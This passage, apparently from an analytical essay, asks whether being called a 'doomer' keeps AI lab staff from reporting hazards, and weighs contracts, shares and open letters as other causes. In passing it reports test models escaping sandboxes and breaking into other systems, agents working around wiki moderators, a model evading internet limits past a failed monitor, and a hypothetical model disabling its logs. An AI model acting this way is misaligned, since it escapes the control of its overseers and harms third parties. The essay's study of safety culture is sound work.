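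Colleagues saw three people post about safety and then lose their jobs. Morrison and Milliken thought that such a sequence could silence a whole organisation, even when the two events are unrelated. Colleagues may therefore have stopped raising concerns before they knew whether the posts had led to the job losses, and this could have happened without anyone calling the three "doomers".

David Robinson's essay appeared in The Atlantic two days later. In his three and a half years at OpenAI, he had led transparency work on the safety team, overseen the safety reports for 12 launches (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026), and led the drafting of the company's current safety framework. He thought that his former colleagues were clever, hard-working people who tried to make good choices, but that the company was rushing from launch to launch without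 the care the technology now needed.

Robinson said OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error", as quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). The company releases something, finds out what is wrong with it and fixes it. He argued that this method guarantees occasional failures, and that the failures grow as the models do. He wanted labs to work more like nuclear power plants, with slow planning and several layers of backup, so that one human mistake can't lead to disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote, as quoted in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). He said he had never met a colleague at OpenAI who had worked on safety in aviation or nuclear power, or on risk control in finance.

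In an interview introduced by Simon (2026), *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, Robinson told NPR that OpenAI's "culture is broken". The complaint in his essay was about overconfidence and haste, although the quote could easily be taken to mean a culture of mockery. Haste can stop a warning even when nobody uses a pejorative label, as it did in some of the incidents that Manapragada and Bruk-Lee collected. For example, someone who must finish a safety report by Thursday may drop an odd result because there is no time to investigate it.

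OpenAI answered that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. According to Constantin, the company also said it was making sure its models would not become more capable than it could safely manage. In these statements, OpenAI did not dispute Robinson's description of the culture.

Strangers on the internet did mock him. 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, collected some of their comments. One person proposed that anyone who quits an AI company for reasons of conscience should have to disclose how many shares they own and how many they have sold. Others were tired of such essays, which they felt appeared every two weeks. Some suspected a publicity stunt for OpenAI's stock market listing.

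These people were accusing Robinson of hypocrisy, which is nearly the opposite of calling him a doomer, because a doomer believes his own warnings. The financial suspicion is reasonable in general, since people who leave often hold valuable shares and have less money at risk in speaking out once those shares have vested. But it fits Coxon poorly, because he left Anthropic two months before he would have received any of its stock, though he still owned some of OpenAI's. One commenter defended Robinson by saying that such attacks would only make more people keep quiet. That may be true of people considering publishing an essay, but an engineer who tells her manager about a bad test result is unlikely to be accused of cashing in.

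### Cases that don't rest on a leaver's word

A company's own account of a warning is useful because, unlike a former employee's, it can't be attributed to a grudge against the company. OpenAI published such an account in May 2025, the week after it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and agreed with them so readily that OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after the update. OpenAI wrote that some expert testers had said before the launch that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

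Results from the formal tests and a small user trial looked good. OpenAI had no launch test for excessive flattery, so the testers had no score to support their unease. The people responsible for the launch knew about that unease, weighed it against the good results and went ahead, which OpenAI later called the wrong decision. The company said it would be willing to block future launches because of testers' impressions, even when the results looked good.

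Here the testers raised a warning, someone relayed it, and the decision-makers considered it before overruling it. OpenAI mentions no label, though a company apologising in public would be unlikely to mention one. "Slightly off" sounds like softened wording, with the same mild tone as the invented "some odd logging behaviour", but the phrase comes from OpenAI's summary and the testers may have been blunter. They were in much the same position as Roger Boisjoly on the night before Challenger's launch, when NASA's managers had data and he had a strong suspicion he couldn't quantify.

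OpenAI's internal debate about the Tumbler Ridge account also involved employees who had not left the company. Some of them wanted to call the police and said so. Whether OpenAI should have called is a hard question, because a company that reported every violent conversation would send police to the homes of many people who were only writing fiction.

It is less clear what anyone said before the break-ins of 2026, when models being tested got out of their closed environments and into other people's systems. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's on-call staff misjudged the early signs, so they let the test continue. This seems to have had more to do with familiarity than with fear of ridicule. Engineers who see models misbehave every day may stop finding it remarkable, much as NASA grew used to falling foam.

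Fortune (2026) describes what may have been an even earlier sign. AI agents used a German wiki as a message board, and one posted a workaround when moderators began deleting the pages in June. Outside researchers found that the activity stopped abruptly after visitors connected with OpenAI came to the site. They inferred that OpenAI employees had probably learned what the agents were doing and shut them down. If so, someone noticed a hazard and acted on it, but OpenAI apparently never disclosed it. It is not known whether the employees told anyone above them or just treated the activity as a nuisance to clear up.

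No public account seems to describe an OpenAI or Anthropic employee who predicted such a break-in and was ignored or laughed at. That could be because nobody predicted it, or because anyone who did still works there.

OpenAI strengthened its controls after the Hugging Face incident, but they failed again. According to 爱范儿's summary of Robinson's essay, a model in training got around the limits on its internet access, and the monitoring system alerted staff but did not shut the model down automatically as it should have. An automatic monitor will keep raising alarms even if staff are dismissive, and nobody has to risk their reputation to raise them. Labs that rely more on such alarms will depend less on brave employees at the first step of escalation, though a person still has to decide how to respond.

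Warnings sometimes do reach people who act on them. In the same week that Robinson published his essay, OpenAI shelved the launch of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had failed the company's own safety tests. Somebody had to report those results, and somebody with power had to accept an expensive and embarrassing delay. It probably helped that the bad news was a failed test with an agreed standard, whereas the GPT-4o testers had only a feeling.

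### Overruled or silent?

A lab that overrules warnings needs different remedies from one whose staff are afraid to give them. Leike and the GPT-4o testers were overruled. By most accounts, the OpenAI employees who wanted to call the police were too. Aschenbrenner got a response from the board and then lost his job. A rule against mockery would not have helped any of them. They might have needed a decision-maker with more time, more independence or less money at stake.

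None of the people who left says they found a specific hazard and kept quiet about it, or toned it down, for fear of being called a doomer. Such testimony would be the strongest support for the hypothesis, but its absence is only weak evidence against it, because these are the wrong people to ask. Someone who resigns with an essay in a national newspaper has shown that she can bear a good deal of public criticism. A colleague who was too nervous to speak in a meeting is unlikely to tell millions of people about it, especially since she would have to admit that she knew of a danger and did nothing.

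An invented example shows how much this could distort the picture. Suppose 100 employees each notice a hazard. Forty keep quiet for fear of a label, and 60 speak up. Managers fix 45 of the 60 problems and overrule the other 15 people, three of whom resign and publish their stories. The public reads three accounts, all about warnings that managers heard and rejected. Readers wouldn't learn about the 45 warnings that worked or the 40 employees who kept quiet, even though silence was more than twice as common as being overruled.

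Overruling staff can also keep others silent later. An engineer who watches experienced testers lose an argument may conclude that her own doubts will change nothing, and so not raise them. If an interviewer asked her about the word "doomer", she might well agree that nobody likes to be called one, even though the label had little to do with her decision.

The accounts are also mostly one-sided. Former employees choose which events to describe, and some are angry. Employers often decline to discuss individual staff, and they may have good legal reasons, but outsiders then hear little of the employer's side. Exit contracts may have kept other accounts from becoming public. OpenAI's description of the GPT-4o launch is the exception, because the company gave evidence against itself.

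The table lists the cases in rough date order. "None reported" means only that nobody has publicly mentioned a label, which is weak evidence that nobody used one.

| Case | Raised? | Relayed? | Acted on? | Label? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, weak security | Yes, in a memo | He took it to the board himself | Directors questioned the leaders, and OpenAI later fired him | "Racist" and "unconstructive", by his account |
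| Kokotajlo, research on risk | Some researchers felt discouraged from publishing, he says | Unknown | Unknown | None reported |
| Leike, priorities and computing power | Yes, over a long period | Straight to the leaders | Overruled | None reported |
| GPT-4o testers, odd behaviour | Yes, as an impression | Yes | Considered and overruled, wrongly in OpenAI's later view | None reported |
| Tumbler Ridge account | Yes | Yes, on most versions | Nobody called the police before the shooting | None reported |
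| Sharma, "the world is in peril" | Only in general terms | Unknown | Unknown | None reported |
| Hitzig, advertising in ChatGPT | In public, and perhaps inside too | Unknown | Executives had already chosen the policy | None reported |
| Agents on a German wiki | Employees apparently noticed | Unknown | Someone apparently stopped the agents | None reported |
| Signs before the Hugging Face break-in | Yes, staff noticed them | As far as on-call staff | They let the test continue | None reported |
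| Coxon, the race to superintelligence | In public, on resigning | No specific report to relay | Neither company replied at first | "AI doomer", in a headline |
| Wang, Korbak and Balesni | In public posts | Unknown | OpenAI fired them, over sensitive information by its account | None reported |
| Robinson, haste and overconfidence | In public, after leaving | Unknown | OpenAI said it was improving its safeguards | Online commenters implied that he was a hypocrite |

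## What besides labels keeps lab employees quiet?

People who have left AI labs rarely mention pejorative labels in their accounts. A contract or a large shareholding could silence employees even if nobody has ever called them doomers, and there is better evidence for both than for labels. However, much of that evidence concerns what staff tell the public rather than whether they report hazards to their managers.

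### Contracts that forbid criticism

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign the company's exit agreement because its non-disparagement clause would have barred him from criticising OpenAI. According to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI whistleblower support group AIWI, his refusal put at risk shares he had already earned. News outlets valued them at about $1.7 million to $2 million, and he said they made up roughly 85% of his family's net worth. He still had to keep to the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined.

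OpenAI's exit agreement banned former staff from criticizing the company for life. Vox's reporting, quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, adds that they could not even acknowledge that the agreement existed. More than 500 people may have signed such an agreement. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and that he hadn't known the exit papers threatened to do so. Gizmodo reported on leaked documents that suggest he did know, because he and other executives had signed papers containing the threat.

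OpenAI changed its policy within a week of Vox's first article. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the company promised not to cancel anyone's earned shares, dropped the non-disparagement clause from its exit papers and released former employees from it unless both sides had promised not to criticise each other. Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms in its standard severance agreements, though it says it never tied them to shares. It began removing them in June 2024 and said it would not enforce the old ones.

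Other labs have disclosed less. In January 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, scored companies on whether they had made clear that such agreements don't restrict whistleblowing about safety. Anthropic got 10 out of 10, OpenAI and Google got 7, and Meta and xAI got zero. A zero means the company has published no such assurance, so it doesn't show that staff have signed anything restrictive.

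These terms applied to people who had left, so they didn't stop an engineer from telling her manager about a faulty monitor. They could have had an indirect effect, because colleagues who stayed might never learn what had driven someone out. But the terms could deter only people who knew about them. In a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a former employee who now works at METR wrote that it had probably never occurred to them that OpenAI could take back their shares.

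The contracts may also have kept staff from going to regulators, who could act if a lab's own managers did not. In July 2024 anonymous whistleblowers asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate whether OpenAI had illegally restricted staff from reporting to regulators, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. The commission has not disclosed any action.

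The next month, Senator Charles Grassley took up the complaint in a letter to Altman (Grassley, 2024). He asked how many employees had requested OpenAI's permission to give information to federal authorities, and whether the company had granted it. Employees who have to ask permission can't report anonymously, because asking identifies them to the company.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, Jacob Hilton, Kokotajlo and 11 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked labs to stop using non-disparagement terms against people who criticise the labs over risk, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also asked the labs to protect employees who disclose confidential information about risks after other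 routes have failed.

The signatories wrote that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns "except to the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". By their account, the contracts still let them raise concerns with their companies, and their complaint was closer to saying that doing so was futile.

Some of the letter's signatories also feared retaliation. All four who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either lab to sign openly. The letter doesn't mention mockery, although someone who wants to be taken seriously may prefer not to bring it up.

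Platformer's newsletter article that day, *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, complained that the group gave few details. Kokotajlo's only specific allegation in the same day's New York Times was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer accepted that the contracts might explain the vagueness, but expected sceptics to conclude that "AI doomers" were once again predicting disaster without evidence.

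If that is right, a confidentiality agreement can make an employee's warning easier to dismiss with a label. "Our monitor missed 11 attacks out of 200" is hard to dismiss as doomerism. If she has to leave out the monitor and the numbers, the public hears only that AI is dangerous. Her manager can hear the full warning, so the problem should be much smaller inside the lab.

### Shares and jobs

Anthropic's employees became extremely rich, at least on paper, when the company went public on 19 November 2026. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, reports from a company filing that employees held about 1.8 billion options to buy shares at an average price of $2.91, and more than 1.1 billion shares' worth of other equity. At the offering price of $83, that comes to

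1.8 billion × ($83 − $2.91) + 1.1 billion × $83 ≈ $235 billion

or about $44 million for each of roughly 5,300 employees. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth…*, likewise puts the average above $40 million. Early employees pull the average up a long way. An estimate that Cameron cites has at most 2,800 people holding more than $10 million.

An employee's fear of dismissal depends on how much of her equity has vested, meaning she keeps it if she leaves. Jacob Coxon told Axios that nothing vests at Anthropic until an employee has been there for six months. The totals in the filing don't separate vested from unvested shares, so they don't show how much staff could still lose. If an engineer has $10 million in unvested shares and thinks that making a report would raise her chance of dismissal by one percentage point, her expected loss from making it is $100,000.

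Employees who own shares in their lab have a financial reason not to criticize it publicly, because criticism can lower the share price. An internal report may protect the price, because a public disaster would probably cost shareholders more than fixing the problem. Just before a stock offering, though, employees could have a reason to avoid internal reports too, because a delayed launch might lower the price when everyone hopes to sell.

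Some people give up the money, as Coxon did when he left Anthropic and as Kokotajlo was prepared to do, but they are unusual. Nobody knows how many of the hundreds of others who left OpenAI on its terms had concerns to raise.

Employees may also worry about their job prospects, since there are only a handful of frontier labs. One applicant told Axios that Anthropic's culture interview includes a question about putting the mission before the future share price. The applicant had revealed only an interview question but still asked to remain anonymous for fear of losing job opportunities.

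The later careers of the "Right to Warn" signatories are more reassuring. Nanda still works at Google DeepMind, where he leads a team, and two former OpenAI employees who signed, William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, now work at Anthropic. Still, they are safety researchers with scarce skills, and Anthropic is the lab most likely to sympathise with them.

Colleagues' financial interests may also discourage employees from raising concerns. Three former Anthropic employees and two people familiar with the company told Nolan (2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*) that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic remained true to its vision of putting safety and humans at the centre. According to Axios, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has questioned whether newer employees join for the right reasons. If most of a team is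 counting on the share price, an engineer who asks for a two-week delay is asking her colleagues to risk their own money, and they may be quicker to call her a decel.

### Keeping a say in decisions

Some staff have feared that speaking out would reduce their influence. In early 2024 the company Gladstone AI published a report, commissioned by the US State Department, for which it spoke to more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. Jeremie Harris, who co-wrote the report, told TIME that many of those who shared concerns were struggling with the thought that they would probably lose their say in key decisions if they blew the whistle publicly (Perrigo, 2024, *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought*).

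Some of their concerns were fairly specific. One person thought their lab couldn't contain the human-level AI it expected to build soon. An expert with direct knowledge of one lab said it was gaming its safety tests. These people told Gladstone in private, so they were not entirely silent, and Perrigo doesn't say in the article whether they had also told their managers.

Harris was summarising other people's motives and gave no count, and the labs have changed a lot since 2024. A more recent case suggests that some staff can speak publicly and expect to keep their influence. Fortune (2026) reported that when Coxon resigned in September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly confirmed some of what Coxon had written. But Anthropic's leaders talk about catastrophic risk, and the company warned of "existential risks to humanity" in its stock prospectus, so Hubinger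 wasn't contradicting them. An employee who publicly called the next launch unsafe would risk more than he did.

Staying quiet to save credibility makes less sense inside the lab, because an employee who never mentions a hazard has no influence over it.

### Less careful rivals

An employee may also think a warning is pointless because of what other companies will do. Fortune describes a theory that no rival would act as responsibly as one's own lab, so that lab has the best chance of working out how to build extremely powerful AI safely. On this view, a delay can do harm by letting a less responsible company get ahead.

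Suppose an engineer thinks that a two-week delay would prevent 10 units of harm, but that letting a rival gain two weeks would cause 9. The value of her report, b in the earlier inequality, falls from 10 to 1, and she stays quiet even if nobody would think less of her for speaking. Anthropic's spokesperson told Nolan that the company aims to show that a company can build AI carefully and also succeed commercially. An employee who accepts that strategy may be tempted to reason like the engineer and see a missed launch as a setback for safety.

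The theory applies only to warnings that would slow the lab down. It doesn't cover a monitor that misses 11 out of 200 attacks, which needs repair whatever Google does. Coxon, who heard this kind of reasoning at work, told Axios that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pushing ahead.

A sense of futility can also push employees to go public, because those who give up on their managers may turn to journalists instead. Grassley's letter recounts a Washington Post report that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o's safety tests to meet a launch date it had set itself, and that this led several current and former employees to speak out.

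### People who see no hazard

Many employees say nothing because they have no concerns to report. Platformer wrote that most OpenAI staff seemed content after Altman's return in 2023. Their shares may have been part of the reason, but they may also have been sincerely content. Similarly, an engineer who looks at the 11 runs and sincerely blames a bug in the test has no concern to raise.

Even people who fear extinction disagree about which companies are most dangerous. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Many of Anthropic's staff joined because they believed roughly the opposite. If one of them doesn't repeat Adler's warning in a meeting, it is most likely because she thinks he is wrong.

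Money can make it hard to tell disagreement from silence. An evaluator whose shares would lose value if she called a model unsafe has a reason to find it safe, and she may not notice this influence on her judgment. A survey of employee silence wouldn't count her, because she wouldn't be withholding anything.

### How a label could work through the other reasons

An engineer who fears being called a "doomer" may mainly fear the consequences. She would lose influence if executives stopped listening to people with that reputation, and she could lose shares if managers laid those people off first.

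| Reason to keep quiet | Effect on a report to a manager | Effect on a public statement | What a label could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Little direct effect | Strong, especially at OpenAI before May 2024 | Vague statements become easier to dismiss |
| Shares and jobs | Depends on whether managers punish reports | Stronger, as criticism can lower the share price | Dismissal seems likelier |
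| Influence | Some, if she is saving her credibility | Strong in the 2024 interviews | Executives seem less likely to listen later |
| Futility and rivals | Discourages requests for delay more than repairs | Can discourage or provoke | This report seems less likely to succeed |
| Honest disagreement | No concern to report | No concern to voice | Colleagues may dismiss a worry before examining it |

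Adding the job to the earlier inequality shows how these effects combine. The engineer now speaks when

p × b > q × L + r × M

where r is the chance that speaking costs her the job and M is what she would lose with it, including unvested shares. Suppose b is 10, L is 8 and M is 40. The table compares a lab where nobody mocks worriers much with one where people do. All the numbers are invented.

| | Little mockery | More mockery |
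|---|---|---|
| Expected benefit, p × b | 0.20 × 10 = 2.0 | 0.14 × 10 = 1.4 |
| Expected cost of the label itself, q × L | 0.05 × 8 = 0.4 | 0.10 × 8 = 0.8 |
| Expected cost to job and shares, r × M | 0.02 × 40 = 0.8 | 0.03 × 40 = 1.2 |
| Benefit minus costs | +0.8, so she speaks | −0.6, so she stays quiet |

If an interviewer asked the engineer in the second lab why she kept quiet, she would probably mention her job, the larger of her two deterrents. But she would have spoken up if the mockery had been rarer, or if she had faced the same mockery with no job or shares to lose (1.4 − 0.8 = +0.6). Both deterrents caused her silence, and it makes no sense to assign a percentage of it to each.

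A careful survey could easily understate the label's effect. To isolate the fear of mockery, researchers might compare only employees who feel equally secure in their jobs and equally able to change things. In this example, they would find the 0.4 that mockery adds directly, which alone would not have silenced the engineer. They would miss the other 1.0 of the total change of 1.4, which comes from the label's effect on p and r.

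It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and blame the label for silence that has another cause. A manager who hates delays might joke about doomers, ignore reports and get rid of people who make them. His team would often hear the word "doomer" and rarely report concerns, even if the word itself had no effect.

Sudden changes can help separate some of these causes. At Anthropic, an employee's first shares vest after six months, but her fear of mockery presumably doesn't change on that date. If hazard reports jumped just afterward, money would be the likely reason. The effect of OpenAI's release of former staff from non-disparagement terms in May 2024 is harder to isolate, because the leaders of its superalignment team resigned the same month, and either event could have changed what people were willing to say.

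A similar test of the label would need a team that suddenly stopped saying "doomer" while its manager, launch schedule and employees' shares stayed the same. That would rarely happen, because a team is most likely to drop the word when a new manager arrives or after an accident, and either could also change how safe people feel about reporting.

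## If labels silence people, why did so many insiders speak publicly in 2026?

In the summer and autumn of 2026, more than a thousand lab employees signed a public statement of concern about AI, and several said AI could kill everyone. People who dreaded being called doomers would be very unlikely to do that. This is the strongest evidence against the idea that the label silences lab staff, though the signatories were not reporting specific hazards.

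### The July letter

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, employees of several frontier labs published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They saw "a real risk" that AI would soon improve too fast for people to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but did not ask any company to slow down yet.

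Many of the signatories were very senior, including Dario Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, Meta's chief scientist, and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind.

SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports 1,134 signatories on the first day. The count had reached 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison (2026), and roughly 1,400 by mid-September, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*.

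A small share of staff signed the open letter. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, quotes a tally by Andrew Trask, who divided the early signatures by each company's LinkedIn headcount.

| Company | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

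About 96% of staff at these companies had not signed the letter. Most probably had ordinary reasons, such as disagreeing with it, working in sales or never having heard of it. But fear of a label could have kept a few hundred of them from signing without making the letter look much different.

Signing was also unlikely to offend an employer, at least at Anthropic and OpenAI, because both companies endorsed the letter. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls Altman a leading proponent of acceleration, but even he said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". In 2024, all four current OpenAI employees who signed the "Right to Warn" letter withheld their names, but they were criticising their own employer, whereas the 2026 signatories wanted something from the government.

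The organisers' choice of words probably helped too. thezvi argues that a letter about "pace" was easier to sign than one about a "pause" or "slowdown", and that "stop" would have lost many signatures. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns to halt the development of superintelligent AI, complained that the letter was "softpedaling". Signatories could support it and still deny being decels. One OpenAI employee said something similar, assuring "accelerationist followers" that signing did not mean favouring a stop.

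### Current staff who agreed with Coxon

In September, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, some of his colleagues backed him under their own names. Evan Hubinger, who led alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", Axios reported. He put the chance at more than 10% within a decade and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who led another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that AI could cause human extinction within a few years. Julie Steele, who works on safety at OpenAI, said the industry needed to slow down.

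Marks added that, in general, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If he is right, senior staff, whose contempt would harm a worried engineer most, are the least likely to feel it. But he was giving his impression and cited no figures, and senior staff may also risk less by speaking candidly. Junior engineers may be just as worried but say less about it, in which case Marks would have underestimated their concern.

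Hubinger soon posted a clarification, saying that he considered today's models low risk and was worried about future AI that could repeatedly improve itself (The Rundown AI, *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*). When CNN asked Anthropic for comment, the company pointed to this second post (CNN, *‘Gambling with our lives’: Another AI employee quits over safety concerns*). Someone may have asked Hubinger to calm things down, but nobody has reported that. He had no need to retract anything, because his first post was already about the next decade.

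### Mockery from outside

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, dismissed Coxon's warning at a defence conference, saying it was easy to get caught up in "this sort of doom loop". The Pentagon was in a legal dispute with Anthropic at the time, so he was not a neutral judge.

Journalists used ruder labels. Gizmodo ran the headline *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*, and The Information ran *What Anthropic Doomsayer Jacob Coxon Saw*. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "doomer posting". Coxon told Time that "doomer" was "kind of insane", and he also found the word "doom" silly.

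The computer scientist Cal Newport called the insiders' rhetoric "deranged" and compared them to prophets of a new messianic age (Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*). He was angry because they believed AI could kill everyone and kept building it, not because he thought they were too cautious. He wanted them to stop work on the most dangerous kinds of AI agent. Gary Marcus, another longtime critic of the industry, objected without using a label, saying he knew of no realistic scenario in which AI killed everyone.

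All these people worked outside the labs. No public account seems to describe a colleague or manager mocking Hubinger, Marks or Steele, though a remark in a private chat would probably not have become public.

There is also no report that either company punished them. But OpenAI dismissed three researchers who had posted about safety, and whatever its reasons, an employee deciding whether to post that October had a frightening example as well as some encouraging ones. Coxon seems to have gained from the attention. Gizmodo thought he would have more career choices afterwards than he had the week before.

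### Perhaps the label never had much force

Insiders may have spoken openly in 2026 because "doomer" was never much of an insult among people who build AI. Jasmine Sun had made the same point about the labs in June. In a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, which Nolan cites, the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly bad. The figure rose to 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI. Hubinger's estimate had therefore been fairly ordinary for years.

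On this view, staff spoke up in 2026 because OpenAI's models had attacked another company and because many employees thought AI would soon do much of the work of building its successors. They would presumably have spoken earlier if they had been as alarmed then.

The survey measured private beliefs, though, and people can hold a belief for years before they are willing to mention it to their boss.

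### Perhaps numbers made it safe

Alternatively, the label may have held people back until their bosses and enough of their colleagues had spoken. In the earlier calculation, an engineer who saw a 0.3 chance of being labeled had an expected loss of 2.4. If her signature is worth only 1 to her on the same scale, she won't sign alone. Once her chief executive's name is on the list, she might put the chance at 0.02. Her expected loss then falls to 0.16 and she signs, although her opinion of AI hasn't changed.

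Some employees did want people to know what others thought. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the letter helped establish "common knowledge" that the industry might need a way to coordinate. Earlier in the year, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees had signed a letter opposing government pressure over military AI. They said they wanted to create "shared understanding", and that the pressure would work only "if none of us know where the others stand", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. This describes pluralistic ignorance fairly well, but the signatories were worried about companies giving in to the government and did not mention mockery.

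The timing of the July signatures fits the safety-in-numbers explanation less well. About four-fifths of the roughly 1,400 final names were on the letter on the first day. If many people had been waiting for others to sign, more should have joined after seeing over a thousand names. But the organisers may have told people privately who else had signed, in which case those waiting would have signed before the letter came out.

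People can also come to agree with a statement because many others have signed it. Lichtenberg describes research on information cascades, in which people adopt a belief because many others have endorsed it, without relying on their own judgement, so some late signatories may have had no hidden worry to reveal.

### Perhaps it only affects specific reports

The public statements were nearly all general views about AI risk. Several commentators complained about this in Coxon's case. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) wanted emails, screenshots and examples of executives ignoring warning signs. The journalist Ian Krietzberg said Coxon was "not blowing the whistle" on either company, because he had revealed no private information about what they did.

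A label might deter hazard reports even in a lab where everyone talks freely about extinction. A report that a model switched off its log in 11 of 200 runs might delay a launch by two weeks, while a general warning that AI could kill us all delays none. The report also implies that a particular team has missed something, and it can turn out to be wrong within days, whereas nobody can yet refute a forecast about the next decade.

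Hubinger's clarification suggests another reason. In its August risk report, Anthropic judged that its current models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's wishes, though it acknowledged weaknesses in that assessment. An Anthropic employee can publicly worry about future AI and still agree with the company, but may contradict its published position by calling a current model dangerous.

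A good objection to this is that "doomer" refers to a general belief, so general statements, rather than specific warnings, should attract the label. The objection seems right for people like Hubinger, who have already made such statements. It is weaker for the thousands who have said nothing in public, and for anyone who is happy to be known as a pessimist about the 2030s but would hate to be known for raising false alarms at work.

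Some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI said publicly in 2026 that they fear AI. This refutes the broad version of the hypothesis, that the label "doomer" keeps lab staff from admitting such fears, at least at those two companies. Whether the label stops an engineer from sending her manager an awkward test result is still unknown.

### Labs where worry is normal

Staff at different labs probably react to the label differently. The signing rate at Anthropic was about three times OpenAI's and five times Google's. thezvi noticed many names from Meta and thought xAI was the one conspicuous absence. The signing rates fit Coxon's impression that Anthropic's staff understood the stakes and OpenAI's had not fully grasped them. But staff are probably more likely to sign a letter if their chief executive signs it, whatever they believe, and the organisers may have known more people at Anthropic.

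Axios' *Behind the Curtain* describes a typical Anthropic employee who spends nights and weekends with other AI obsessives, discussing whether the technology will cure cancer or destroy humankind. Among such colleagues, someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated may be the one with the unpopular opinion. If Marks is right about seniority, she also disagrees with most of her bosses. She might worry that they will think her reckless or suspect that she joined for the shares.

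A sceptic's silence could also do harm, because a complaint that a safety test measures nothing useful is itself a warning about a hazard. No sceptic at Anthropic appears to have said publicly that she felt unable to speak, but that is weak evidence that sceptics feel free to speak, because people who feel silenced, whether sceptics or doomers, are unlikely to say so publicly.

People who share a pessimistic outlook may still not report ordinary faults. An engineer who often discusses human extinction may think a missing log entry is too trivial to mention.

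### Telling the explanations apart

A lab could learn a good deal from its own records and a few anonymous questions.

| What to look at | If the label never had much force | If numbers made it safe | If it deters only specific reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff messages from before July 2026 | Junior staff speak freely about extinction | They avoid the subject, or play it down | They speak freely about extinction but cautiously about faults |
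| Hazard reports after a manager signed the letter | No more than in other teams | A larger rise than in other teams | Little change |
| Findings that signatories admit withholding | Few, and for other reasons | Fewer after July than before | Still some, for fear of seeming alarmist |

The last row may be the most revealing. If people who had publicly signed a warning about AI admitted to later withholding a test result for fear of looking alarmist, willingness to sign would be a poor guide to willingness to report. The same survey should also ask whether anyone had kept quiet about a warning they thought was exaggerated.

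Counting reports before and after the letter would not be enough to measure its effect, because the Hugging Face break-in became public a week earlier and must have made people more watchful. Comparing teams within one lab would help. Suppose teams whose managers signed went from 10 reports a month to 16, while the others went from 10 to 13. The break-in could explain a rise of 3 in both groups, and the managers' signatures might explain the other 3 in the first group. But the managers who signed may already have been better listeners, and their staff may have trusted them more when the alarming news arrived.

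## Can reporting channels protect people from being labelled?

Anonymous reporting channels do more to protect people from being fired than from being ridiculed. A lab can't easily stop its staff from calling each other doomers, but it can let an engineer report a hazard without her colleagues knowing it was her. OpenAI has an anonymous channel, and California now requires one at the largest AI developers.

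### What a channel can do about stigma

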